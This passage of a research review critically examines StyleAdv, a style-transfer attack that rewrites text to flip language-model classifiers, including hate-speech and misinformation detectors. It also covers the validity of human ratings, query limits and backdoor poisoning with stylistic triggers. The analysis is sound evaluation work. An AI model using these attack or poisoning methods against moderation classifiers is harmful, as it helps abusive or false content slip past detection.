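| SCPN | 553.2, 432.9, 479.0 | 3.20, 3.43, 3.29 |
| GAN | 4,643.5, 1,321.7, 752.3 | 3.34, 9.26, 3.93 |

StyleAdv also had fewer grammar errors than SCPN on the other two datasets, but the gap in perplexity was often small. On AG's News, perplexity against BERT was 338.8 for StyleAdv and 343.7 for SCPN. On hate speech, SCPN had the better (lower) perplexity against BERT, 223.1 to StyleAdv's 263.3, despite the paper's claim that StyleAdv consistently outperforms its rivals on every measure.

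Neither score measures how the rewrite differs from the original sentence. If "This is an infuriating film" were rewritten as "This is a wonderful film", the result would have no grammar errors and probably a low perplexity. The scores are useful for finding garbled sentences, which raters can't easily label, but they can't show whether a readable sentence has kept its label.

Using GPT-2 to measure fluency may also favour StyleAdv, because STRAP is built on GPT-2 and tends to produce words to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. Mukherjee and colleagues describe GPT-2's perplexity as a usual estimate of fluency in style transfer research, so Qi and colleagues were following normal practice. But they give no scores for the original reviews, so it is hard to tell whether 228.7 is good or merely better than SCPN's score.

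When Kassem and Saad repeated the comparison on SST-2 with BERT, the order was reversed, with StyleAdv at a perplexity of 1,115 and SCPN at 468. They used a larger version of GPT-2 and had lowercased the text and removed its punctuation, which may explain part of the difference. A separate grammatical acceptability classifier gave the two attacks almost equal scores, 58.3 and 58.5 out of 100. StyleAdv's advantage in fluency therefore seems less certain than the original figures suggest.

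Kassem and Saad also measured how well the rewrites kept the meaning of the original reviews, in two ways. StyleAdv scored 76 on embedding similarity, slightly above SCPN's 73. They then used a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and averaged its scores for implication in both directions. StyleAdv scored only 57 on this measure, while SCPN scored 73. Mutual implication is the stricter test, because a rewrite that drops or adds a claim should fail in at least one direction. StyleAdv's lower score suggests that its rewrites changed the content more often than SCPN's.

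### The hate-speech exception

Both paraphrasing attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues guess, without testing it, that the dataset contains many distinctive abusive words, that the classifiers rely heavily on them, and that they are hard to replace by paraphrasing.

The explanation is plausible for hateful sentences. If a slur remains in every rewrite, a classifier that relies on slurs will assign the same label whatever the style. Clean sentences might also be hard to flip, because a paraphraser would have to add something that looked abusive.

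But abusive words can't explain why the flip rates are still so high. Qi and colleagues do not give the class balance of their test set. If it resembles the published data, about 88 of every 100 correctly classified sentences are clean and 12 are hateful. Flipping every hateful sentence would then produce only 12 flips, but StyleAdv flipped about 51 in 100 against BERT, so at least 39 of the 88 clean sentences must have had a rewrite that BERT labelled hateful. The minimum is 47 for ALBERT and 19 for DistilBERT.

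These would be clean sentences that the classifier labeled hateful after restyling. Some rewrites may actually have become more abusive, since STRAP can strengthen an insult or invent a detail. In other cases the classifier may have relied on something besides abusive words. Separate flip rates for clean and hateful sentences would help settle this. The released script can attack one class at a time, but the paper gives only combined rates.

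A newer rewriting model might have less trouble replacing abusive words. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) found in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that large language models often replace crude or toxic wording with euphemisms. This could raise the flip rate on hate speech, but some of the softened sentences might no longer be hateful.

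### One rewrite or many

A simpler test would be to rewrite every test sentence once and measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 sentences correctly. After one rewrite of each, it gets 10 of those 90 wrong but 4 of the other 10 right, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If further rewriting eventually flips 80 of the original 90, the flip rate is 89%. The drop in accuracy shows the effect on someone who happens to write in another style. A persistent attacker can keep rewriting a sentence until the classifier gets it wrong, and the flip rate measures how often that succeeds.

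Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, used the simpler kind of test. GPT-3.5 rewrote each news item once in the style of each of four publications (CNN, The New York Times, The Sun and the National Enquirer). The researchers didn't select the versions that worked best against the detector, and they reported the average AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake item as more suspicious than a random real one (0.5 is chance). An ordinary detector trained on all the available data still scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on the restyled items from three datasets. We can't convert these scores into a flip rate, but a detector with these scores is clearly far from failing on nine items out of ten.

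Kassem and Saad's results also suggest that searching makes a large difference. They included a paraphraser that received no feedback from the classifier. Five classifiers correctly labeled 63–90% of its paraphrases, but only 28–37% of the rewrites that StyleAdv selected. Some of this gap must come from differences between the rewriting models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

The number of tries also affects comparisons between classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a text-retrieval model before and after training meant to make it more robust. The training seemed to reduce the attack's success rate dramatically when the search ran for up to 128 steps, but the improvement looked much smaller with up to 512 steps and more candidates at each step. *LBA* (2026) reports that another attack that sees only predicted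 labels kept improving as its query limit rose. StyleAdv's limit of 50 queries is a reasonable guess about a real attacker's resources, but a classifier that withstands 50 queries might still fail after 500.

Some later work defines success differently. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used StyleAdv to restyle passages in scientific papers before language models reviewed them. They counted an attack as successful if the total of the model's scores for eight aspects of the paper rose by at least one point. Because a paper has no single correct total, this success rate measures how easily an author can raise a score rather than counting errors in the sense Qi and colleagues intended.

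### Later searches over styles

Park and colleagues also built a system, AdStyle, that searches for new styles instead of using a fixed list. It shows a language model earlier rewriting instructions with their scores, |0.5 − AUC|, and asks for a new instruction that will confuse the detector more. A score of zero means the detector is only guessing. Park and colleagues avoid instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because they think reversing the detector's answers would disrupt the content as well as the style. They also ask a language model what share of the rewrites keep their meaning, and favour instructions with a high share. StyleAdv has no comparable check. Because AdStyle uses the rewrites as training material, Park and colleagues report no flip rate for the search.

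The closest successor with published flip rates is TREPAT, by Przybyła and colleagues. It attacks misinformation classifiers, normally with the same 50-query limit as StyleAdv. The researchers chose this limit because social media sites are thought to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. They tried six instructions for a language model, including "rephrase", "simplify" and requests for more formal or informal wording, and used separate development data to choose the best one for each task.

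Asking the model to change the style worked best. Informal wording was most effective for news and encyclopaedic text, and formal wording for social media threads. But on a score that combines flips with similarity to the original, the best style instruction was only 7% to 25% better than simply asking the model to rephrase, depending on the task. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from rewording in general, at least for these mild styles.

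TREPAT has two versions. The simple one sends complete rewrites to the classifier. The full one splits each rewrite into small changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and combines the changes that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The full version requires the classifier's numerical score, which Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge a real platform would usually hide.

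| Task (BERT classifier, 50 queries) | Average length | Predictions changed, simple version | Predictions changed, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 56% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 17% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 30% | 19% |

All these rates are lower than StyleAdv's on film reviews, even though TREPAT uses a newer language model. TREPAT isn't necessarily the weaker attack, because the tasks are different and some of the texts are far longer. The simple version changed more predictions but moved further from the original meaning. On propaganda, its automatic similarity score was 0.54, against 0.71 for the full version. An attacker can therefore raise the flip rate by making less faithful rewrites, which would look like an improvement if the flip rate were the only measure.

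The ranking also depended on the query limit. Both versions of TREPAT did better than attacks that replace individual words when the limit was 10 to 100 queries, but one of the word-replacement attacks did best at 250.

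## Whether the rewritten sentences keep their label: the human ratings

A changed prediction is a mistake by the classifier only if the rewritten sentence still has its original label. Qi and colleagues had people check a sample of the film-review rewrites that had counted as successful attacks. About half of the StyleAdv rewrites they checked no longer had the sentiment of the original review.

### The validity study

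Because of the cost, the study covered only SST-2. Qi and colleagues drew 200 successful examples at random for each of the three attacks. Three annotators independently judged whether each example had the same sentiment as the original. An attack's validity is the share of its examples that a majority of annotators judged to have the same sentiment.

| Attack | Same sentiment as original | Validity | Flip rate against BERT | Flip rate × validity |
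|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 99 of 200 | 49.5% | 91.47% | 45.3% |
| SCPN (syntactic paraphrase) | 86 of 200 | 43% | 52.84% | 22.7% |
| GAN | 6 of 200 | 3% | 26.42% | 0.8% |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that all three attacks do poorly on validity, which they describe as a common, unsolved problem. But they also list validity among the measures on which StyleAdv consistently beats its rivals, and a sample of 200 is too small to support that claim. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 percentage points for StyleAdv. The 95% margin is therefore about 7 points either way, so StyleAdv's true validity could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 56%.

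StyleAdv leads SCPN by 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. If the two attacks were equally valid, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. StyleAdv's lead over the GAN is far too large to be due to chance.

The last column of the table estimates how often an attack finds a rewrite that people and BERT label differently. StyleAdv's 45% is about half its flip rate, but it is still a lot of errors and twice SCPN's figure. That advantage comes almost entirely from StyleAdv's higher flip rate. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly compares each attack's ordinary success rate with a "real" one, which includes only the successes that human readers think kept the original meaning. In a perfect attack, both rates would be high and almost equal.

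The 45% depends on treating the annotators' majority view as the true label and on applying the 49.5% to attacks on BERT, although Qi and colleagues don't say which of their three classifiers the sampled examples had fooled. It also includes only one rewrite per review: of those that fooled BERT, the one closest to the original by embedding similarity. If that rewrite had lost the sentiment, another of the 50 might have kept it and still fooled BERT, in which case 45% would be too low.

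### Why searching for flips selects bad rewrites

The search selects rewrites that change the classifier's prediction, which favours sentences that have lost their original label. A validity of 49.5% therefore doesn't mean that half of all STRAP's rewrites lose their label.

Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of changing a review's true label, the tries are independent, and the classifier never makes a mistake. When the label changes, the classifier correctly changes its answer, and this counts as a successful attack. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 41% for 5 tries and over 99% for 50. With 50 tries per review, a perfect classifier would therefore seem to fail on almost every review.

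Now suppose that the classifier also has a 10% chance of misreading any given rewrite. There are two ways to get a flip:

- The label changes and the classifier reads the rewrite correctly: 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
- The label stays the same and the classifier misreads the rewrite: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

If the label changes and the classifier also misreads the rewrite, the two cancel out in a two-class task and there is no flip. Half of all flips are therefore invalid, although only a tenth of all rewrites have lost their label. More generally, if c is the chance of a changed label and e is the chance of a misreading:

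invalid share of flips = c(1 − e) / [c(1 − e) + e(1 − c)]

The invalid share is one half whenever c and e are equal, and it rises as the classifier improves. With c still at 10%, cutting e to 2% makes 84% of the flips invalid, because the classifier makes few real mistakes for the attack to find. Low validity can therefore result from a good classifier as well as from a bad rewriting system.

A small chance of a flip per rewrite can also produce a high flip rate over many tries. If tries were independent, a 4.8% chance per rewrite would produce BERT's 91.47% flip rate after 50 tries.

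The 50 rewrites of a review are correlated because they all start from the same text and go through the same paraphraser, which may drop the same key word each time. In the extreme case, STRAP would spoil the label in every rewrite of one review in ten and in no rewrite of the others. A perfect classifier would then appear to fail on 10% of reviews, however many rewrites were tried. The true figure would lie between 10% and the 99% for independent rewrites.

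Correlation could also make the rewrites found by long searches less valid than those found by short ones. Reviews that easily confuse the classifier will tend to flip early, and the rest may flip only when a rewrite damages their meaning. Qi and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the validity of early and late successes, but they report only one figure per attack.

Training a paraphraser to produce flips creates a similar pressure. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) rewarded a paraphraser for lowering a sentiment classifier's confidence in the correct label. The paraphraser received no reward if its output failed automatic checks, including one for contradicting the original and one for low embedding similarity. Even with these checks, it could soften a sentence of either class by adding a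 phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end, so the researchers banned this. They also had to limit changes in length to prevent very short sentences.

Some of the successes they print still look doubtful. In one original sentence, net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. In one rewrite, sales "were limited to" EUR 49.8 million "from EUR 59", and the classifier's prediction changes from negative to neutral. The rewrite drops part of a number and replaces "decreased" with a vaguer phrase, so the new prediction is at least understandable.

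### Ratings without a search for flips

The best way to measure the effect of the search would be to rate a random sample of all StyleAdv's rewrites, including those that didn't change the classifier's answer. Qi and colleagues report no such ratings, but research on backdoor attacks offers a rough substitute. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered sentences to a classifier's training data so that a feature such as biblical style later triggers an answer the attacker chose. These attacks don't need to try 50 versions of each sentence to find one that fools the classifier.

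*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports how five hired graduate students, all native English speakers, labelled the sentiment of 600 sentences. These were 100 original SST-2 sentences and 100 from each of five rewriting methods, mixed together. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) compares people's labels for 60 rewritten sentences per method with the original labels. Both studies tested STRAP's biblical style and a syntactic paraphraser, which Gupta and colleagues limited to one unusual sentence structure.

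| Text rated | Study | Searched for flips? | Sentences | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | You and colleagues | No | 100 | 97% |
| STRAP, tweets | You and colleagues | No | 100 | 89% |
| STRAP, Bible | You and colleagues | No | 100 | 78% |
| STRAP, Bible | Gupta and colleagues | No | 60 | 80% |
| STRAP, five styles | Qi and colleagues | Yes | 200 | 49.5% |
| Syntactic paraphrase | You and colleagues | No | 100 | 80% |
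| Syntactic paraphrase | Gupta and colleagues | No | 60 | 62% |
| Syntactic paraphrase | Qi and colleagues | Yes | 200 | 43% |

The two ratings of STRAP's biblical style are close, at 78% and 80%. Without a search, STRAP seems to lose the label in roughly one rewrite in five for the Bible and one in nine for tweets. These rates are too high to ignore, but far below the 50.5% that Qi and colleagues found among flips. The studies used different raters and asked slightly different questions, so the search may not explain the whole gap. For both kinds of rewriting, though, the gap is in the direction the calculation predicts.

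If STRAP changed the label in 20% of rewrites, a classifier error rate of about 20% would give a validity of 49.5% under the formula. This estimate is rough because it ignores correlation between tries and treats every lost label as a reversal. But it shows that a flip rate above 90% and a validity near 50% are compatible with a classifier that labels four out of five restyled reviews correctly.

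Some unsearched rewrites keep their label because they change little. You et al. show a review that calls a film a "routine, harmless diversion and little else", which STRAP's "tweet" version leaves unchanged. Such a copy is certain to keep its label and can't change a classifier's prediction. A search for rewrites that flip the prediction therefore discards all the copies, and a smaller share of the remaining rewrites keep their label.

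A later study may show an even stronger selection effect. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven native English speakers labelled 20 sentences from each of several attacks. Only 17.7% of the syntactic paraphrases kept their label, compared with 92.9% of the unaltered sentences. You and Lowd suggest ungrammatical text and lost content as possible causes. But they also say that all their attacks favoured the rewrites that an untampered classifier was most likely to get wrong. If the rated sentences were selected this way, that would help explain why 17.7% is so far below the 80% and 62% in the table.

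Each percentage in that study is based on at most 20 sentences, so a few sentences could change it by many points, though not from 18% to 80%.

### Rewrites by large language models

Large language models did much better in these ratings, partly because the researchers told them which sentiment to write. You et al. asked GPT-3.5 for biblical or tweet-like versions with a specified sentiment, and raters agreed with that sentiment for 98 of 100 biblical sentences and all 100 tweets. When You and Lowd used Llama 3, raters agreed for 86.7% of the biblical sentences and 100% of the tweets.

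An instruction like this preserves the label but lets the content change. GPT-3.5's tweet about the "routine, harmless diversion" calls the film a "total snooze" and ends with the hashtag "#Boring". The review is still negative but much harsher than the original. If a classifier mislabeled this tweet, the error would be real, but the new content might have caused it rather than the style.

When the prompt gives no instruction about sentiment, the rewritten sentence is less likely to keep its label. You et al. mention that GPT-3.5 occasionally changed the sentiment by accident. In one example, a complaint that a film has "little humor to lighten things up" became "lots of wooly humor to brighten things up" when rewritten in the style of a sheep.

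### What a yes-or-no judgement leaves out

The annotators in the 2021 study could say only whether the sentiment was the same. A "no" might mean that praise had become criticism, in which case the classifier's new label was correct, or that the sentence no longer expressed a clear opinion, so neither of SST-2's two labels fitted.

You and colleagues also let their raters answer "unclear", and unclear sentences were more common than reversed ones. Of the 22 biblical STRAP sentences that failed to keep their label, 12 were unclear to the raters, 5 produced a tie, and only about 5 had the opposite sentiment. If StyleAdv's flips fail in the same way, many of them are sentences that nobody could label with confidence, rather than classifier errors or correct responses to a reversed review.

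A graded scale would distinguish a weakened opinion from a reversed one. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, used such a scale to check 5,581 altered texts, each rated by five crowd workers. A text kept its label if the workers' median score fell on the same side of the midpoint as the original label. One attack in the collection replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which would move the score far across the midpoint. Replacing "dreadful" with "disappointing" would probably move the score less and leave it on the same side.

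The quality of the raters also matters. You et al. first used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, accepting only workers in the United States with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Seven workers judged each sentence, and their majority view matched the correct label for only 103 of 199 unaltered reviews, barely better than chance. The graduate students who replaced them labeled 97 of 100 correctly.

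This makes the 49.5% look doubtful, since three annotators guessing at random would produce a majority "yes" about half the time. The 2021 annotators probably weren't guessing, though, because random answers would also have given the GAN about 50%, and it got 3%. Qi and colleagues could have settled this by including unaltered reviews or simple paraphrases, but they report no such control.

The human ratings cover only film reviews, so the other two tasks remain unchecked. Hate speech needs checking most, because StyleAdv's flips there include many clean sentences that the classifier labelled hateful after rewriting. Rewording can't change the label of an AG's News article, so raters could instead judge whether the article's section was still recognisable. Multiplying the flip rates on these tasks by 49.5% would be a guess, because rewrites can lose their labels in different ways on different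 tasks.

### Natural sentences with the wrong label

Qi and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise restyled sentences as machine-made. The sentences came from their backdoor attack, which used STRAP's biblical style. Annotators saw 40 restyled reviews mixed with 160 ordinary ones and had to say which a machine had distorted. Again, three people judged each one and the majority decided.

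The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the number of altered sentences that people caught (TP), the number they missed (FN) and the number of false alarms (FP):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An F1 score of 100% means that people caught every altered sentence with no false alarms. F1 was only 15.09% for the biblical sentences, compared with 85.37% for an attack that inserts meaningless strings such as "cf" and 83.33% for one that inserts the sentence "I watch this movie".

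The published scores imply that annotators caught 4 of the 40 biblical sentences and wrongly flagged 9 of the 160 ordinary ones. They caught 35 of the 40 sentences from each insertion attack. Gupta and colleagues mixed 50 biblical sentences with 150 ordinary ones and got a similar F1 score, averaged over altered and ordinary sentences, of 0.57, compared with 0.51 for Qi and colleagues.

People can find a rewritten sentence natural even if it hasn't kept the original label, so naturalness alone doesn't make it a good adversarial example. One review says that John Leguizamo may be a dramatic actor, "just not in this movie". Gupta and colleagues give a syntactic paraphrase of it: "If Mr. Leguizamo can be a dramatic actor, he can be a comedian." The paraphrase is grammatical, and someone who hadn't seen the original would have little reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, but it no longer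 criticizes the film.

A sentence can also look tampered with and keep its label, as in "This is an infuriating film cf", which is still obviously negative. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) had people rate the two properties separately for attacks that replace words. They thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the least clear texts but only 25.5% of the clearest. A fluent sentence with the opposite meaning would therefore have a good chance of seeming unaltered.

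The naturalness test also used different sentences from the validity study. Its sentences were all in biblical style, and the backdoor attack had not searched them for ones that changed the classifier's prediction. The validity study used successful attacks in any of five styles. The results therefore don't show that 90% of StyleAdv's successes would escape notice, or that half of the biblical sentences in the naturalness test had lost their label.

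Raters can sometimes spot restyled text easily. In You and Lowd's study, they missed only 36% of the biblical sentences written by Llama 3. These raters had practised on examples, and half of the sentences they saw were altered, compared with a fifth in the 2021 test. A large language model may also write more conspicuous biblical English than STRAP does. GPT-3.5's version of the "routine, harmless diversion" sentence begins with "Lo", while STRAP's has no archaic words.

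### Checking the label of every success

Human ratings are expensive, so studies usually check only a sample and leave the reported success rate unchanged. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports both a raw and a checked success rate for each attack. Its benchmark tests decision models, which take an instruction and return a choice, a judgement or a score instead of free text. The tasks include filtering spam, choosing software tools and classifying sentiment on SST-2.

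An attack counts toward the checked rate only if two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both give the original answer to the altered question. They answer independently, without seeing the correct answer. People reviewed the text edits only later, when the researchers put together a small final set, so the checked rates don't reflect human judgement.

The researchers built their attacks against a model called Jev. Across all tasks, at least one attack changed Jev's answer for 69.7% of the inputs it had originally got right. The figure fell to 36.6% when the successful edit also had to pass the check. When the researchers tried the same edits on five other models, the rates were 39–52% without the check and 12.5–22.5% with it.

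Results for individual attacks on SST-2 show how much the raw rates can mislead.

| Attack on Jev, SST-2 | What it changes | Raw success rate | Checked success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Charmer | Characters | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| TextFooler | Words | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| SememePSO | Words | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| PromptAttack-S2 | Whole sentence | 8.2% | 6.1% |

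SCPN, the paraphrasing method that Qi and colleagues used for comparison, did worst. It changed Jev's answer on 12 of 98 inputs, but only one of those 12 rewrites passed the check. Most character edits passed. For example, Charmer turned "god awful" into "god aiful", which changed Jev's answer from negative to positive, although any reader would still recognise the insult. PromptAttack-S2, which has a language model paraphrase the sentence and filters the results for similarity, had few successes, but most of them passed too. Rewriting a whole sentence doesn't always change its label.

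The checked rate can leave out real errors, because the benchmark discards any edit that fools one of the two checking models as well as Jev, even if a person would still answer correctly. It could also include false ones, if both checking models gave the original answer to a text whose meaning had changed.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had people label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. In *DecisionRobust*, only about 40% of TextFooler's successes on SST-2 passed the check. The stricter test in *DecisionRobust* may explain part of the difference. Jev may also be harder to fool than the older network in the 2019 ratings, and with a better classifier, a larger share of the changed predictions come from sentences whose correct label has changed.

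Lan and colleagues' checked rate counts an input if any edit both changed the model's answer and kept the label, while the 45% estimate for StyleAdv is based on a single chosen rewrite per review. Applying Lan and colleagues' rule to all 50 of StyleAdv's rewrites would give a better estimate of how many reviews have at least one valid adversarial version. *DecisionRobust* doesn't provide this estimate, because none of its attacks uses style transfer. Its closest test is a baseline that paraphrases each input four times with no target style and no feedback from Jev. On SST-2, this changed Jev's answer for 2 of 98 inputs, and one of the two passed the check.

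## Flips caused by unfamiliar language

About half of the StyleAdv successes that people checked kept their original sentiment, so the classifiers were wrong about those. These errors may not be specific to style, because any equally unfamiliar wording might have caused them.

### Three causes of a flip

A rewrite can change a classifier's prediction for three reasons, and more than one can apply to the same sentence:

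1. The rewriting changed the true label, so the new prediction may be correct.
2. The language is unlike the training data, and the classifier is less reliable on such text whatever its style.
3. The classifier treats style as a cue. For example, it has learned to associate archaic words with praise, and it gives them more weight than what the sentence says.

Researchers call the second cause distribution shift. In its simplest form, the probability p(x) of a text x differs between training and testing, while p(y | x), the probability that x has the label y, stays the same. If style transfer changes a text's correct label, the problem is different, because the researcher has attached the wrong y to the new text.

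Only the third cause is specifically about style. If a classifier is using style as a cue, its errors should lean towards one class.

Research on backdoor attacks has shown that classifiers can learn style as a cue. In these attacks, altered training examples teach the classifier to associate some feature, the trigger, with a class the attacker chooses. The classifier still works normally on text without the trigger.

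A classifier can learn to associate a style with a label from very few examples. You et al. added about 70 positive reviews in biblical style, written by GPT-3.5, to the 6,920 training reviews of SST-2, an increase of 1%. The trained classifier then labelled 92.0% of negative biblical reviews as positive. Raters had agreed with the intended sentiment of nearly all GPT-3.5's biblical sentences, so most of these positive labels were real errors. Nobody planted a cue like this in the classifiers that StyleAdv attacked, so we can't assume that style affected them in the same way.

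### Style attacks on models with no backdoor

Backdoor studies are also useful because they usually test a classifier on only one rewrite per sentence. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran the rewritten test sentences from several backdoor attacks on models with no backdoor. They trained each model once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, then measured how often each version predicted the attacker's chosen class.

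| Test set | Trigger | BERT without backdoor | BERT with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Inserted string | 8.92% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Unusual sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| SST-2 | Biblical style | 79.98% | 94.70% |
| SST-2 | Song lyrics | 85.34% | 91.49% |
| AG's News | Unusual sentence structure | 6.02% | 94.09% |
| AG's News | Biblical style | 83.27% | 97.64% |
| AG's News | Song lyrics | 86.78% | 96.02% |

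The inserted string has almost no effect until someone plants the backdoor, which is how a trigger should behave. With the style attack, by contrast, a single rewrite put about 79% to 85% of SST-2 test sentences in the attacker's class across four styles and three models, even though the models had no backdoor.

Shen and colleagues therefore propose a new measure of a backdoor's strength, the attack success rate difference. If f_p is the poisoned model, f_c the clean one, T the set of rewritten test sentences and S the share that a model assigns to the attacker's class, then:

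difference = |S(f_p, T) − S(f_c, T)|

For BERT on SST-2, this measure is 91.08 points for the inserted string, 72.72 for the unusual sentence structure and only 14.72 for biblical style. It is a sensible control, but its maximum depends on the clean model. If the clean model already assigns 80% of sentences to the attacker's class, a backdoor can add at most 20 points. The measure also can't separate the three causes of a flip, because all of them contribute to S(f_c, T).

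To find out why clean models did so badly, Shen and colleagues examined SST-2 reviews rewritten as poetry. They used perplexity to identify sentences unlike the training data, and classed 21.1% of the rewrites as out of distribution. They also ran a program that flags wrongly labelled examples, read the flagged sentences, and confirmed that the attacker's class was now correct for some of them, such as "this is the great work of polanski". They do not report how many.

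These two explanations leave much of the effect unexplained. BERT assigned 79.45% of the poetry rewrites to the attacker's class, so even if those included every out-of-distribution sentence, another 58% of the test set flipped for some other reason. Changed labels probably don't account for that many. When You and colleagues had people label biblical rewrites from the same system, only about 5 in 100 had clearly reversed sentiment. Measuring perplexity may have missed some unfamiliar sentences, since a language model can find fluent verse easy to predict even when it is unlike a film review. The size of the unexplained share is also a reason to doubt the 79.45% figure.

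### The conflict with StyleAdv

The news results give a stronger reason for doubt. AG's News has four equal classes, so three-quarters of its test articles start outside the attacker's class, and a backdoor test normally counts only those. Shen and colleagues reported that one rewrite moved 82% to 87% of them into the attacker's class when the model was a clean BERT. Even the lowest figure, 82.27% for poetry, would mean that one rewrite changed the predictions for about 62% of the whole test set (0.8227 × 0.75).

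StyleAdv could try up to 50 rewrites of each article from the same system, including some in the style of poetry, and succeeded if the classifier assigned even one of them to any wrong class. It still flipped only 58.36% of BERT's correct predictions on AG's News.

StyleAdv's flip rate leaves out articles that BERT got wrong from the start, so the two percentages have slightly different denominators, but this doesn't remove the conflict. For song lyrics, the clean-model figure is 86.78%. Even if all of BERT's original mistakes were among the articles that moved, about 62% of the articles it had labelled correctly would have flipped after one rewrite. Each team trained its own copy of BERT and may have used different rewriting settings, but such differences are unlikely to make one try more effective than 50.

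One possible explanation is that the clean-model figures for style are really *accuracies*, meaning the share of rewrites that the model assigned to their original class. Shen and colleagues don't present them that way, so this is a guess, but several details fit it:

- The printed examples of changed labels include two with "positive" as the attacker's class and two with "negative". An attack of this kind normally has a single target class, whereas a test set with its original labels would contain both.
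- On hate speech, the clean-model figures run from 88% to 91%, close to the models' ordinary accuracy.
- BERT sent only 6.02% of news articles with unusual sentence structures to the attacker's class, so a figure above 80% for restyled articles is surprising.

If these figures are accuracies, a clean BERT misclassifies about 20% of film reviews and 17% of news articles rewritten in biblical style. That would easily explain StyleAdv's flip rates, since an attacker with 50 tries will often find a rewrite that BERT misclassifies.

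The paper has other irregularities. Its summary of the differences repeats the same values for all four styles, essentially those for biblical style. For example, it lists a difference of 14.72 points for BERT on SST-2 in every style, although the paper's own success rates give 6.15 for song lyrics. Shen and colleagues also report that ONION, a defence that deletes words that seem out of place, fails against style attacks. But most of the differences they list with ONION are the same, to two decimal places, as those without any defence. This would be very unlikely if ONION had altered many of the sentences.

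Testing a clean model is still a good idea, and ordinary errors may well explain some of the success of style backdoors. But the claim that a single rewrite defeats a clean classifier four times out of five needs evidence from another source.

### Lower error rates in other backdoor studies

Two later backdoor studies suggest a much lower rate. Both tested models with only a little poison in their training data, though neither reports how a fully clean model handled the restyled sentences. Because poisoning trains a model to assign the attacker's class to restyled text, a clean model should do so no more often than these lightly poisoned ones.

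Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of BERT's training data with positive reviews in biblical style. The model then labelled 17.0% of negative biblical reviews as positive. With 5% poisoned, the figure rose to 31.5%, far below the 80% that Shen and colleagues reported without poisoning.

You and colleagues used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, also with 1% poison. When STRAP generated both the poison and the test sentences, the model labelled 19.1% of negative reviews in biblical style and 11.7% of those in tweet style as positive. With an inserted string as the trigger, which had almost no effect at this level of poisoning, the rate was 6.9%. That is probably close to the model's ordinary error rate on negative reviews, so the restyling and the poison together added about 12 points for biblical style and 5 for tweet style.

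| Study and style | Negative reviews that the model labelled positive | Rewrites that lost their label, according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, tweets | 11.7% | 11% |
| You and colleagues, Bible | 19.1% | 22% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Bible | 17.0% | 20% |

The model's mistakes are about as common as the sentences that people could no longer label correctly. They may not be the same sentences, because the raters judged positive reviews as well as negative ones, and they found many of the sentences they no longer labeled correctly unclear rather than reversed in sentiment. But the similar rates make it less likely that many of the model's mistakes were on sentences that people could still read correctly.

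These studies count only negative reviews that become positive. If unfamiliar text tends to push a classifier towards "negative", they would miss most of the mistakes, which would be on positive reviews.

The result for hate speech is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that BERT labelled 55.3% of hateful sentences as clean after biblical rewriting, again with 1% poison. But hateful sentences are so rare in this dataset that a classifier can miss many of them and still be over 90% accurate, so BERT may have already mislabelled some of the 55.3% before they were rewritten.

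### One rewrite per sentence

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *DecodingTrust*. They used STRAP to rewrite 872 SST-2 sentences in four styles, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were current models at the time, to classify the sentiment. They made one set of rewrites with greedy decoding (p = 0) and a more varied set with p = 0.6. They didn't search for rewrites that would fool the models, so the results measure ordinary accuracy on restyled text.

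They also tried two milder changes. One added misspellings and extra spaces. The other replaced modern words with Shakespearean ones, such as "doth" for "do", and left the rest of the sentence alone.

GPT-4 scored 94.38% on the original sentences, 93.81% on the misspelled ones and 92.66% on those with Shakespearean words. GPT-3.5 scored 88.65%, 87.39% and 83.26%. Both models did worse on STRAP's full rewrites.

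| Style of rewrite | GPT-4, p = 0 | GPT-4, p = 0.6 | GPT-3.5, p = 0 | GPT-3.5, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 90.37% | 90.60% | 82.00% | 80.96% |
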